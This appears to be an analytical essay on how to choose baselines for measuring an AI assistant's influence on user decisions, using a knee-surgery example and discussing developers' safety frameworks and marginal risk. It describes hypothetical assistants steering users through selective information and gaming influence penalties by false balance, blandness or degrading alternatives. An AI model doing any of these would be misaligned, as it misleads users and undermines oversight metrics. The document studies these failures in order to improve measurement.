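If the baseline is silence, a world without the assistant, or Maya's own course, she doesn't get the assistant's information. A developer who uses any of these baselines therefore counts useful information as influence. A neutral answer avoids this because Maya gets a reply in the comparison case too. The assistant's influence is then the difference between its reply and a fair one.

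The first table about Maya's knee included a "balanced answer", after which 50% of people like her choose surgery. At least four different replies could fit that description.

### Four definitions of neutral

A neutral answer might give each option equal space, contain everything true and relevant, or be the average of the answers the assistant could have given. It might also come from a reference model, meaning another AI system whose developer has no stake in what Maya decides.

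Her question could arise in two situations. In the first, her knee is worn, the evidence slightly favours operating, and the assistant gives the pushy answer, after which 65% choose surgery. In the second, a scan shows a dangerous infection in the joint, nearly every surgeon would operate at once, and the assistant tells her so plainly, after which 95% choose surgery. The table gives invented shares choosing surgery after each kind of neutral answer.

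| What counts as neutral | Worn knee: share choosing surgery after the neutral answer | Influence of the pushy answer | Infected knee: share choosing surgery after the neutral answer | Influence of the plain advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space for each option | 46% | 19 points | 60% | 35 points |
| Everything true and relevant | 50% | 15 points | 95% | 0 points |
| Average of the assistant's possible answers | 57% | 8 points | 88% | 7 points |
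| Reference model with no stake | 55% | 10 points | 85% | 10 points |

A developer would want to flag the pushy, exaggerated answer but not the plain advice. Measured against the equal-space baseline, the plain advice has nearly twice the influence of the pushy answer. The average and reference-model baselines give the two answers nearly equal scores. Only the full-information baseline correctly gives the pushy answer a clearly higher score.

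Another problem with equal space is that it depends on how someone lists the options. Surgery gets half the reply if the choice is surgery or no surgery, but a quarter if the choice is surgery, physiotherapy, injections or waiting. A paragraph of weak arguments also takes up as much room as a paragraph of good ones.

Giving full information still requires somebody to decide what is relevant, since Maya won't read 400 trial reports. Wording matters too. Kanwal and Tran cite a classic experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, in which people liked a medical treatment better when they read how many patients survive rather than how many die, although the odds were the same. "99 in 100 survive" and "one in 100 dies" are both true and relevant. The assistant can give both, but one has to come first, and Kanwal and Tran note that the order of questions changes people's answers in surveys.

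The average comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several AI agents learn side by side. Researchers there measure how much one agent's action changes another's behaviour by comparing it with the actions the same agent might have taken instead. For Maya, the baseline would be

$$P_b(D) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a')\,P(D \mid do(a'))$$

where π(*a′*) is the chance that the assistant gives answer *a′*. In the worn-knee case, the assistant gives the pushy answer 60% of the time, the full one (50% choose surgery) 30% of the time, and a refusal (30%) the remaining 10%, which averages to 57%. A developer can estimate the weights cheaply by sampling many replies to the same question.

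But this baseline depends on how often the assistant gives each answer. If it gave the pushy answer 90% of the time and the full one otherwise, the average would be 63.5% and the measured influence 1.5 points. If it always gave the pushy answer, the measured influence would be zero. That result makes sense when the aim is to reward agents for signalling to each other, because an action that never varies carries no signal. A penalty on persuasion based on this measure, however, trains an assistant to be consistent, even if its answers are wrong.

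A reference model doesn't have this defect, because the assistant can't change it. But it can still be inaccurate, even with no stake in the outcome. If it learned about knees from web pages written by clinics, it will repeat the clinics' views. It can also be out of date, and then an assistant that tells Maya about last month's trial loses points for departing from the reference.

### The prosecutor's honest test

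Someone can steer a decision without saying anything false, by choosing what to find out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and a prosecutor who wants a conviction either way. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks the chance is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, what to ask the experts), and the law requires him to report the full result.

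With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With one that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor's best choice is a test that always reads "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and for an innocent one reads "guilty" three times in seven and "innocent" four times in seven. The judge knows all this. When the test reads "guilty", she calculates

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{reads "guilty"}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

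which is just enough to convict. Of 100 defendants, the test reads "guilty" for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones, so she convicts 60. If the test flagged any more innocent people, the chance would fall below 50% and she would convict nobody.

The test has an influence of 60 points relative to no information and 30 relative to full disclosure. Kamenica and Gentzkow define the prosecutor's gain against no information, which suits their question of when persuasion benefits the persuader. But 30 of those 60 points come from convicting guilty people whom full disclosure would also have convicted. The other 30, which are the test's influence relative to full disclosure, come from convicting innocent people.

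The prosecutor's test doesn't help the judge. With no information, she acquits everyone and is right 70 times in 100. With the test, she correctly convicts 30 and correctly acquits 40, so she is again right 70 times. Full disclosure would make her right every time. A penalty based on the no-information baseline would still penalize full disclosure by 30 points, and would not penalize giving her no information.

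A clinic could do the same to Maya. Suppose 30% of people with her pain would benefit from the operation, and everyone with the pain would have it if they thought their own chance of benefiting was at least even. The clinic's assistant offers a suitability questionnaire that flags everyone who would benefit and three-sevenths of those who wouldn't. It truthfully tells the people it flags that half of patients with their result benefit. Then 60% have the operation, and half of them don't benefit. The assistant hasn't hidden anything, because the clinic never asked the questions that would have shown who would benefit. The full-information baseline detects this influence only if "everything relevant" includes facts that a better questionnaire would have found.

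This steering works because the judge's verdict jumps at 50%. If her chance of convicting rose in proportion to her belief, no honest investigation could change the average conviction rate, since her beliefs afterwards must average out to her starting belief, as Maya's did about her heart. Kamenica and Gentzkow find more generally that the persuader gains when the other person wouldn't already do what he wants and small changes in her belief wouldn't change her action. They also assume that he can't distort or conceal the result once he has it. A chatbot's developer has no legal duty to report results that honestly, so the 60% figure assumes an unusually honest persuader and an unusually careful judge.

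### Informing people without a penalty

The best argument for this baseline is that an assistant loses no points for informing people. Measured against silence, the assistant lost 30 points for warning about a dangerous heart condition and none for withholding the warning. Measured against an answer that includes everything true and relevant, it loses 30 points for withholding the warning and none for giving it. The assistant that quietly stopped warning patients at the Northern clinic would therefore lose points for every patient it didn't warn.

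The baseline also works well over time. Suppose that in the comparison case the assistant accurately explains the evidence on Monday, which brings Maya's chance of surgery to 50%. If the real assistant exaggerated and she is at 65%, saying nothing on Tuesday leaves a gap of 15 points, while a correction that brings her to 45% leaves a gap of 5. If the real assistant told the truth, saying nothing leaves no gap, while talking her back down to 40% creates a gap of 10. The assistant therefore does better by correcting an exaggeration and by leaving a truthful explanation alone. The stepwise baseline fails in the first case, and initial inaction fails in the second. The surgeon's appointment isn't a problem either, because Maya also hears the surgeon in the comparison case, so an assistant that kept her away would move her off the baseline.

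These advantages depend on somebody knowing the accurate explanation. Unlike silence, a full-information baseline requires someone to write an explanation for every question, and experts disagree about many of them. This baseline also penalizes an assistant for respecting a patient's wish not to hear the odds. It doesn't answer the moral question of what she is owed in that case. The baseline is at least practical to measure, since a researcher can write the neutral reply and randomly assign people to read it, much as some trials use a neutral chat as the control.

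### A reference policy with a budget

A designer could also use a neutral answer as the reference policy, π₀, in Kanwal and Tran's cap on influence. At each step *t*, the gap between the person's expected preferences θ under the AI's policy π and under the reference is

$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

The cap applies to each gap, and a budget applies to their sum:

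$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0) \le \delta_{\max}\ \text{ for all } t, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0) \le B$$

Within the limits, the AI can be as helpful as possible without being penalized for its influence. This makes limits more attractive than a penalty, which applies to every point of influence.

Let θ be Maya's chance of choosing surgery, with a cap of 10 points and a budget of 100, counted daily. Suppose the assistant frightens her, which puts her 10 points above the reference for five days until she calms down. That uses 50 points and stays within the budget. Suppose instead it teaches her something true that moves her by 8 points, and she remembers it for 90 days. That uses 720 points and exceeds the budget. So with a silent reference policy, the budget favours advice that people forget. If the reference policy would have taught her the same fact, the lesson uses none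 of the budget, while the fright still uses some. The choice of reference, which Kanwal and Tran leave to the context, therefore determines whether the budget mainly limits manipulation or education.

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the reference at any one moment. An assistant may therefore use all 10 points on the first day. To limit speed, the formula would have to cap how much the gap grows from one step to the next. Also, because *d* compares averages, a system that pushed half its users 20 points towards surgery and the other half 20 points away would show no gap.

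They don't claim that any reference is neutral, since any system that structures an interaction makes some choices easier than others. Their stated aim is to govern influence responsibly, without "a theoretical guarantee of neutrality". They also concede that a no-intervention reference falls short when people's existing preferences encode harm, as in addiction or discrimination, because leaving such preferences alone may not protect anyone's agency.

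A separate constraint requires that the expected error in the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences not grow from one step to the next. Monday's exaggeration would violate this constraint, but an accurate explanation would not. The prosecutor's test would also satisfy it. For beliefs that are forecasts, Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring the error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The judge's expected score falls from 0.21 before the test to 0.15 after it, so her beliefs become more accurate on average. But her verdicts are right no more often than before, and half the people she convicts are innocent.

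### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, sets out what the company means by neutral. The October 2025 version forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts, emphasizing information selectively, leaving out viewpoints, or refusing to discuss controversial topics.

The same document has a default rule called "Assume an objective point of view". On factual questions, the assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, it should generally give context without taking a stance, but clearly condemn things like slavery and genocide. When there are several perspectives, it should present the strongest arguments for each and allocate attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

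So OpenAI rejects equal space. Its replacement combines acceptance and evidence, which can conflict. If 80% of surgeons recommend an operation that trials have found no better than exercise, surgery deserves most of the reply based on acceptance but much less based on evidence. The rule gives no weights for the two, so a developer could defend either reply to Maya as proportionate.

It is also unclear whether Maya is asking if the operation works, which is a factual question, or if she should have it, which is a personal decision. OpenAI has a different model answer for personal decisions. When a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, the approved reply begins with the point that only she can decide, and a plain "yes" counts as a violation. That kind of reply would suit some people with worn knees but would be terrible for someone with an infected joint.

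OpenAI guards against that mistake by telling the assistant to answer directly and avoid "false neutrality" when there is no valid opposing perspective. If asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the assistant should say yes, and OpenAI lists a reply about the complexity of the question as a violation.

The rule on omission comes close to the full-information baseline. An assistant lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth", so whether an omission matters depends on what the user would have believed had she known the fact. But the rule covers only deliberate omissions, and an assistant that carelessly leaves out the heart risk changes Maya's decision just as much as one that hides it.

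OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that users and developers can change. If a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the assistant to change his mind, it should give him arguments for taxes. Those arguments influence him relative to a neutral answer, but he asked for that influence. It is more awkward when a developer tells the model to answer from the point of view of someone who opposes affirmative action, because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the person using the product may not know about the instruction. OpenAI says that in ChatGPT itself, the assistant must not let third-party customisation introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

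A clinic could use that freedom to build an assistant that favours surgery. An easily available reference model would be the same model without the clinic's instructions. Comparing patients who get each version would measure the influence the clinic added, but not any leaning in the underlying model, because both versions would share it.

OpenAI has updated the document since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 changes mostly concerned teenagers, and the August 2026 changes clarified, among other things, how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The August changes matter for neutrality because a question can itself be biased. If Maya asks how soon she needs the operation when she may not need one, a reply that discusses only dates is not neutral about whether she should have it.

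Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, says it wants Claude to be unbiased and even-handed on political topics, and wants people across the political spectrum to see it as fair and trustworthy. The second goal concerns reputation. Being trusted by everyone is a different standard from any of the four definitions, because both sides of a dispute can trust a wrong answer and one side may distrust a correct one. For example, an assistant whose goal was to be considered fair by both surgeons and physiotherapists would do best to stay vague about any trial whose results were unfavorable to either group.

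The company also has a constitution, a document on the values it wants Claude to have. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic released a new version on 21 January 2026 that relies more on principles and less on rigid rules, and that it uses this version directly in training, for instance to rank candidate responses. Any idea of balance in the document therefore helps determine which replies the model learns to prefer. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so a hospital using a specialised model couldn't assume that the same standard applies.

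Models also don't always follow their developers' written rules. OpenAI says that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the developers' published rules, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. So the answer that OpenAI's rules prescribe for Maya could differ from the answer its model gives her, which would make them two different baselines.

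### Scoring even-handedness

Both companies also test for political bias. According to the news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, OpenAI's test scores a model on whether it presents political opinions as its own, mirrors and amplifies a user's political language, covers one perspective more than others, dismisses the user's viewpoint, or declines to engage. The article objects that the test doesn't measure whether the information is accurate.

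The objection seems right, and it applies to decisions too. A reply can avoid all five faults and still change what people do by 25 points, for instance by describing both policies fairly but getting one number badly wrong. It can also have one of the faults without changing anyone's mind. The five scores describe the text, whereas influence, as the formula defines it, depends on what readers do afterwards.

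Anthropic has published an automated test of political neutrality, which it ran on Claude and on other developers' models. It reports that its most capable models maintain a high level of even-handedness. It released the test as open source so that others can reproduce the results and improve the measure, though they may still disagree with its definition of even-handedness.

One such test sends a model mirrored requests, such as the best case for a tax rise and the best case against it, and checks that it puts equal effort into both. This is a sensible check for unequal treatment, but it only compares the two replies with each other, so two equally thin essays pass as easily as two equally good ones. It also gives no baseline for Maya's question, because she makes one request and gets one reply.

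### False balance and bland answers

An assistant trained to stay close to an equal-space answer would learn false balance. In the infected-knee case, it loses 35 points for plain advice and none for an equal-space answer. If it switches to the equal-space answer, 35 fewer people in 100 have an operation that nearly every surgeon would recommend. The penalty grows with the strength of the evidence, so the assistant is under the most pressure to soften its advice when that advice matters most.

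Even if the assistant gives each option equal space, it can favour one by choosing weak arguments for the other. OpenAI's demand for the strongest arguments on each side is meant to prevent this, but it needs a judge who knows what those arguments are.

Giving bland answers is the easier way to score well. Suppose a reply tells Maya that surgery helps some people, that others do well without it, and that she should talk to her doctor. A similar reply about politics would avoid all five of the faults on OpenAI's list, because it would express no opinion, amplify nothing, favour nobody, dismiss nobody and not refuse. But the reply leaves Maya about where she started. If the evidence would have moved her from 40% to 50%, a bland reply that left her at 40% would have an influence of 10 points under the full-information baseline, which therefore penalizes it. A reference-model baseline penalizes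 blandness only if the reference answer is informative.

The Model Spec includes an example of an answer designed to carry no information. When a user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, one approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin and answer "YES". Like the random recommender in the simulated feeds, the coin flip follows no strategy. The answer could still push the user towards yes, and if the assistant wrote "YES" every time, it would push all users in the same direction.

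### Who decides what is neutral

Whoever writes the neutral answer decides which replies count as influence. Suppose a regulator, persuaded by a chain of clinics, certified the pushy answer about Maya's knee as neutral. Repeating that answer would then count as zero influence, even though it moves people 25 points away from what they would choose if the assistant didn't exist. Giving the accurate explanation instead would count as 15 points of influence.

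Governments have begun to take an interest in this power. Fortune (2025) reports that President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 that bars federal agencies from procuring AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", and that the order names diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as threats to reliable AI. Few people would object to requiring accuracy, but agencies also have to judge which answers are ideological, and the order has already given them one example. A company that wants federal contracts therefore has a reason to train its models towards the agencies' view of neutrality.

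David Sacks, the White House's AI czar in 2025, also publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. Anthropic released its test under this pressure, although it says it had been training Claude for even-handedness since early 2024, well before the order. It is therefore hard to say how much the politics shaped the test.

Developers hold the same power over far more conversations, usually without a procurement rule to make it visible. Publishing worked examples helps because outsiders can then argue about particular replies. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. OpenAI approves an enthusiastic yes that mentions honouring history and the sacrifices behind the country's freedoms. The reply it marks as a violation brings up the nation's unfinished work on equality and suggests supporting causes that promote equity. OpenAI considers the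 second reply heavy-handed and says it implies that there is a correct way to celebrate. That is a fair reading of what the user wanted, but some readers would call the cheerful reply the partisan one, and a model trained on the pair learns to treat it as the neutral answer.

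## A typical system as the baseline

A developer can avoid deciding what counts as neutral by comparing its assistant with a source that already exists. The replacement question is what Maya would have decided with the source she would otherwise have used. The first table about her knee used a typical assistant, but she might have turned to something else. The influence of the answer she got, after which 65% choose surgery, changes with the source. (The shares are invented.)

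| Source Maya would otherwise have used | Share choosing surgery | Influence of the answer she got |
|---|---|---|
| The previous version of her assistant | 62% | 3 points |
| The average rival assistant | 60% | 5 points |
| A web search | 52% | 13 points |
| A physiotherapist | 35% | 30 points |
| A surgeon | 70% | 5 points, away from surgery |

The previous version of the assistant is the easiest baseline to test, because the company still has it. But this comparison measures only what the update changed, so a company whose assistant has always pushed surgery would get a low score. Using an average of rival assistants requires deciding how to weight them. If one rival has 80% of the users and 63% of them choose surgery, while 48% do at each of four small rivals, the average is 60% weighted by users and 51% if every rival counts equally. If the baseline is human professionals, even the direction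 of the influence depends on whom Maya would have asked.

The most faithful version mixes the sources by how likely she was to use each:

$$P_b(D) = \sum_k q_k\, P(D \mid do(k))$$

Here *q_k* is the chance that she would have turned to source *k*. Suppose that without her assistant, 60% of people like Maya would ask a rival assistant, 25% would search the web, 10% would phone a physiotherapist and 5% would decide alone. Suppose also that 40% of those deciding alone would choose surgery. The mixture is then 54.5%, and the influence is 10.5 points. This assumes that each source would affect every group equally, which is doubtful because people who phone physiotherapists may already be warier of surgery.

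### Why developers compare with alternatives

This baseline suits a company deciding whether to launch a new assistant. If Maya would otherwise get nearly the same answer from a rival's assistant, withholding the new one changes little for her. The company can also estimate the difference the new assistant makes by randomly assigning volunteers to it, the old one or a search engine.

In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue for comparing a new AI system with the process it would replace, because correct answers are often unavailable. It may take years to learn whether an operation was the right choice for Maya, but a company can count how many operations take place next month.

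People who work on AI risk call such a difference "marginal risk", as opposed to absolute (total) risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general and easier to estimate than absolute risk, since catastrophes are rare and depend on context. They list several baselines, including human performance, the models available at some earlier date, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. Other industries use the idea too, as in the European transport regulation principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

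As with Maya's 25 points, an average can hide changes in both directions. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) give an invented example of clinicians looking for cancer with and without AI. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer. Clinicians find 145 of these cancers without the AI and 160 with it. The AI leads them to find 25 cancers they would otherwise have missed and to miss 10 they would otherwise have found, for a net gain of 15.

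Hospitals investigate missed cancers but rarely investigate correct diagnoses. Lehner and Yeo assume that reviews uncover 80% of the misses the AI causes and 1% of the extra cancers it helps find, so the hospital would document eight misses and probably none of the extra finds. They calculate that the AI raises the value of the diagnoses to the hospital from 0.18 to 0.40 in arbitrary units, but that penalties, mostly for the documented misses, reduce it to 0.15. A hospital that considered only its own interests would therefore reject the AI even though it helps patients.

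In 2023, a self-driving Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. A week earlier, a study had found that Cruise taxis had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human-driven ride-hail taxis. California still withdrew the company's licence after the accident, which a human driver would not have caused.

### Two assistants with the same advice

Suppose two assistants, A and B, both give Maya the pushy answer. Either one alone raises the share of people like Maya who choose surgery from 40% to 65%, and hearing the answer twice adds nothing. If we remove A, the share stays at 65% because of B, so A has an influence of zero. The same is true of B. Removing both lowers the share to 40%, so together they have an influence of 25 points. The result is the same if Maya only ever uses A, as long as she would go to B without it.

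This is overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough for the outcome, so removing any one changes nothing. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would set aside the but-for test in such cases and hold every owner liable. Philosophers have also developed accounts of causation for these cases.

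One way to divide the 25 points is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out what a group achieves together. Imagine that the assistants enter the market one at a time. If A enters first, it adds 25 points and B adds nothing. If B enters first, B adds 25 and A adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each 12.5 points. In general, the share of assistant *i* is

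$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

where *N* is the set of all *n* assistants and *v(S)* is the share of people choosing surgery when only the assistants in *S* exist. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* enter before *i*.

Under the Shapley value, the shares always add up to the total, identical assistants get equal shares, and an assistant that never changes anything gets zero. Shapley proved that this is the only rule with these properties that also lets shares from separate problems be added together.

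It also works when the assistants have unequal effects. Suppose A alone brings people from 40% to 65%, B alone brings them to 50%, and together they bring them to 65%. A adds 25 points if it enters first and 15 if it enters second, which averages 20. B adds 10 points if it enters first and none if it enters second, which averages 5. Removing one assistant at a time would credit A with 15 points and B with none, leaving 10 of the 25 points unassigned.

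The Shapley value still needs a baseline, because *v* of the empty set refers to a world without any of the assistants. It also requires an estimate for every combination of assistants, which means 1,024 estimates for ten assistants. The result also depends on how we count the assistants. If A's company sells the same assistant under three brand names, there are four identical assistants with 6.25 points each. The company's total rises from 12.5 to 18.75, but each product's share halves, so a regulator's cap of 10 points per product would give the company a reason to add brands.

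The relevant figure is zero for a company deciding whether to withdraw its own assistant, since Maya would get the same advice from the other assistant. It is 25 for a regulator who can set a rule for both.

### Ten small steps

Suppose a regulator lets a company release a new model if it moves people by no more than 5 points relative to the previous one. The company releases ten generations, each adding 4 points.

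| Generation | Share choosing surgery | Change from the previous model | Change from the original 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 2 | 48% | 4 points | 8 points |
| 5 | 60% | 4 points | 20 points |
| 10 | 80% | 4 points | 40 points |

Every release passes, yet surgery has doubled. This is baseline drift, in which the comparison case moves gradually and hides a large total change. The stepwise inaction baseline has the same weakness with single messages, because it judges each message from wherever the last one left Maya.

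Drift can happen without any company planning it, and it can happen across companies. Two rivals that took turns releasing models, each tested against the other's latest, would produce the same table. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI from those that include the most risk-enabling models already available. Developers are inconsistent about which they use, and the paper recommends that they state their choice.

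If the regulator compared every model with the original 40%, the second generation would fail. But that comparison becomes less reliable over time. If the operation improves, perhaps 50% of people would choose it without AI by the time of the tenth model, and comparing with 40% would count the extra 10 points as the assistant's influence. The comparison is also of little use for judging a particular release, since an eleventh model that gave exactly the same answers as the tenth would still score 40 points.

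A regulator could use both comparisons, with a limit of 5 points per release and 15 points overall. The fourth generation would then fail, at 16 points.

### When the assistant shapes the alternatives

The replacement question assumes that the alternatives are independent of the assistant. They may not be if website owners use it to write pages about knees, or if rival companies train their models on its answers.

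If web search is the baseline, and 52% of searchers choose surgery compared with 65% of the assistant's users, the assistant's measured influence is 13 points. If new pages written with the assistant then close half the remaining gap each year, after two years 61.75% of searchers will choose surgery, and the measured influence will have fallen to 3.25 points. The assistant won't have changed, and its actual effect will have grown, because it will also reach people who never use it.

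With 1,000 users and 1,000 searchers, the company would report about 33 extra operations. Compared with the original web, the users have 130 extra operations and the searchers about 98, or 228 in total.

Contamination between rival systems is harder to detect. If B learned the pushy answer from A, switching A off today changes nothing, because B still gives that answer. If A had never existed, B might have given a balanced one. A test that removes A now therefore includes A's past effect on B in the baseline. Comparing with a world where A never existed avoids this error, but nobody can observe that world.

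A fixed baseline would help. A researcher could save copies of the web and the rival models from before the assistant's release and use them in every test. But the copies would go out of date, and volunteers would still come to the tests with whatever they had learned from AI elsewhere.

### Incentives under a typical-system baseline

Training an assistant to stay near the typical one rewards copying. Suppose ten assistants all leave people at 60%, the accurate answer would leave them at 50%, and each assistant loses a point for every percentage point between it and the average of the other nine. An assistant that switches to the accurate answer loses 10 points, and each of the others loses about 1. If all ten switched together, none would lose points. But no assistant gains by switching alone, so all ten can settle on any shared figure, whether 50%, 60% or 90%, and stay there.

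If the rule sets a limit instead of a penalty, a company can benefit from waiting for a rival to move first. Suppose an assistant may push people up to 5 points beyond its strongest rival, and a company paid by clinics wants to reach 80%. Jumping there from 60% would break the limit, but if a careless rival jumps to 80% first, the company can follow and score zero. Two companies that both want 80% can also get there without a careless rival by taking turns moving to 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%.

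The third incentive is to make the alternatives worse. A company that owns both an assistant and a search engine could favour clinics in its search results and raise the share of searchers who have operations from 52% to 62%. The assistant's measured influence would then drop from 13 points to 3. An AI agent that can publish web pages would have the same incentive if its score depended on a comparison with the live web.

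Removing the comparison from training would not remove these incentives for the company, which can still choose when to release a model and what to compare it with.

### What developers' safety frameworks allow

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for severe risks and respond to them. According to Williams and colleagues, thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, and at least six of these took competitors' models into account in some way.

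These frameworks deal with disasters rather than decisions like Maya's, and most treat persuasion as secondary or omit it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added sections on harmful manipulation in 2025.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has an exploratory threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, where this could reasonably result in additional harm at severe scale. A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI. The company's research partly follows this approach. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a manipulation study that randomly assigned some participants to a non-AI baseline.

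Google uses a different baseline once a model has reached the threshold. To judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google says that if other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, the marginal risk of releasing its own is probably low. So a highly manipulative model would reach the threshold when compared with no AI, but Google might still find its risk acceptable, partly because a rival model is equally manipulative. Google's other listed considerations include the scope of the release and the record of past misuse.

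Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop specifically evaluating its models' persuasive abilities, after recent models had reached "medium" risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and concludes that persuasion doesn't fit its criteria. OpenAI handles persuasion through its Model Spec, by banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

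For the risks it does track, OpenAI also uses two baselines. The first is fixed, which prevents drift: OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons relative to unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The second depends on rivals. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

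If each company must keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's, a race to the bottom should stop just above the level of the least careful developer. This rule works only if companies can measure each other's safeguards accurately. Suppose two companies both block 90% of misuse attempts, both follow the rule, and each underestimates the other by 10 points. The first believes its rival blocks 80% and lowers its own rate to 81%. The second now believes its rival blocks 71% and drops to 72%. The first can then drop to 63% while still believing it is the more careful one.

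Anthropic has changed its position most. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the first version of the company's policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. A later version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because the added risk would be small. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. It argues that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

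The policy has no threshold for persuasion. One of its thresholds, on new chemical and biological weapons, suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023. Anthropic may also defend a release partly by pointing to the risks that other companies' systems unavoidably pose. If it does so when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors, how the comparison affected its decision and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. Readers can then see both the total risk and how much the model adds to it, which partly addresses the problem of drift.

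Meta's February 2025 framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model is critical only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this is the but-for test, and if two models were equally dangerous, neither would count as critical because the catastrophe could occur with the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition.

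### Criticism of marginal risk, and replies

Williams and colleagues argue that relaxing safeguards because a similarly capable model lacks them keeps the total risk the same only under conditions that often don't hold, though they accept that the case for doing so is intuitive. For deliberate misuse, criminals would have to know about the other model, switch to it easily and gain nothing by using both. For accidents, the number of people exposed would have to stay the same.

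The condition about exposure fails for advice like Maya's. Suppose A gives 1,000 users the pushy answer and 65% choose surgery, while B gives another 1,000 the balanced answer and 50% do. B's company then sees that A gives the pushy answer and switches B to it. Relative to A, B now has zero influence. But B's users were never going to switch to A, and 150 more of them have surgery than would have with the balanced answer.

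*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also points out that mature safety-critical industries usually judge risk against fixed criteria and a stable baseline. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline lower its safety standards because a competitor had more fatal accidents.

*Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on LessWrong, makes a moral version of the argument. If a laboratory's poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the existence of another laboratory with equally poor security doesn't make that acceptable. The post adds that a developer can shrink the marginal risk of each step by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed, and that ten companies each adding 1% in a month together add 10%. Its author suggests that a limit on the rate of increase would make more sense, but had not seen anyone propose one.

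A commenter objected that developers justify their work by the belief that they are improving the odds of a good future, not by its small marginal risk. The author replied that the criticism was aimed at the concept's role in policy, not at anyone's personal reasons. Anthropic's argument about who sets the pace is the same kind of reply as the commenter's. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by the person who led it, also replies in this way, and adds that the company had always warned it might drop commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

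The commenter also challenged the post's arithmetic. The author had estimated that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be between a third and a tenth of the total. The commenter imagined three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first such AI built decides the outcome, and it has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of catastrophe is then 89.28%. With two developers it is 86.4%, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points.

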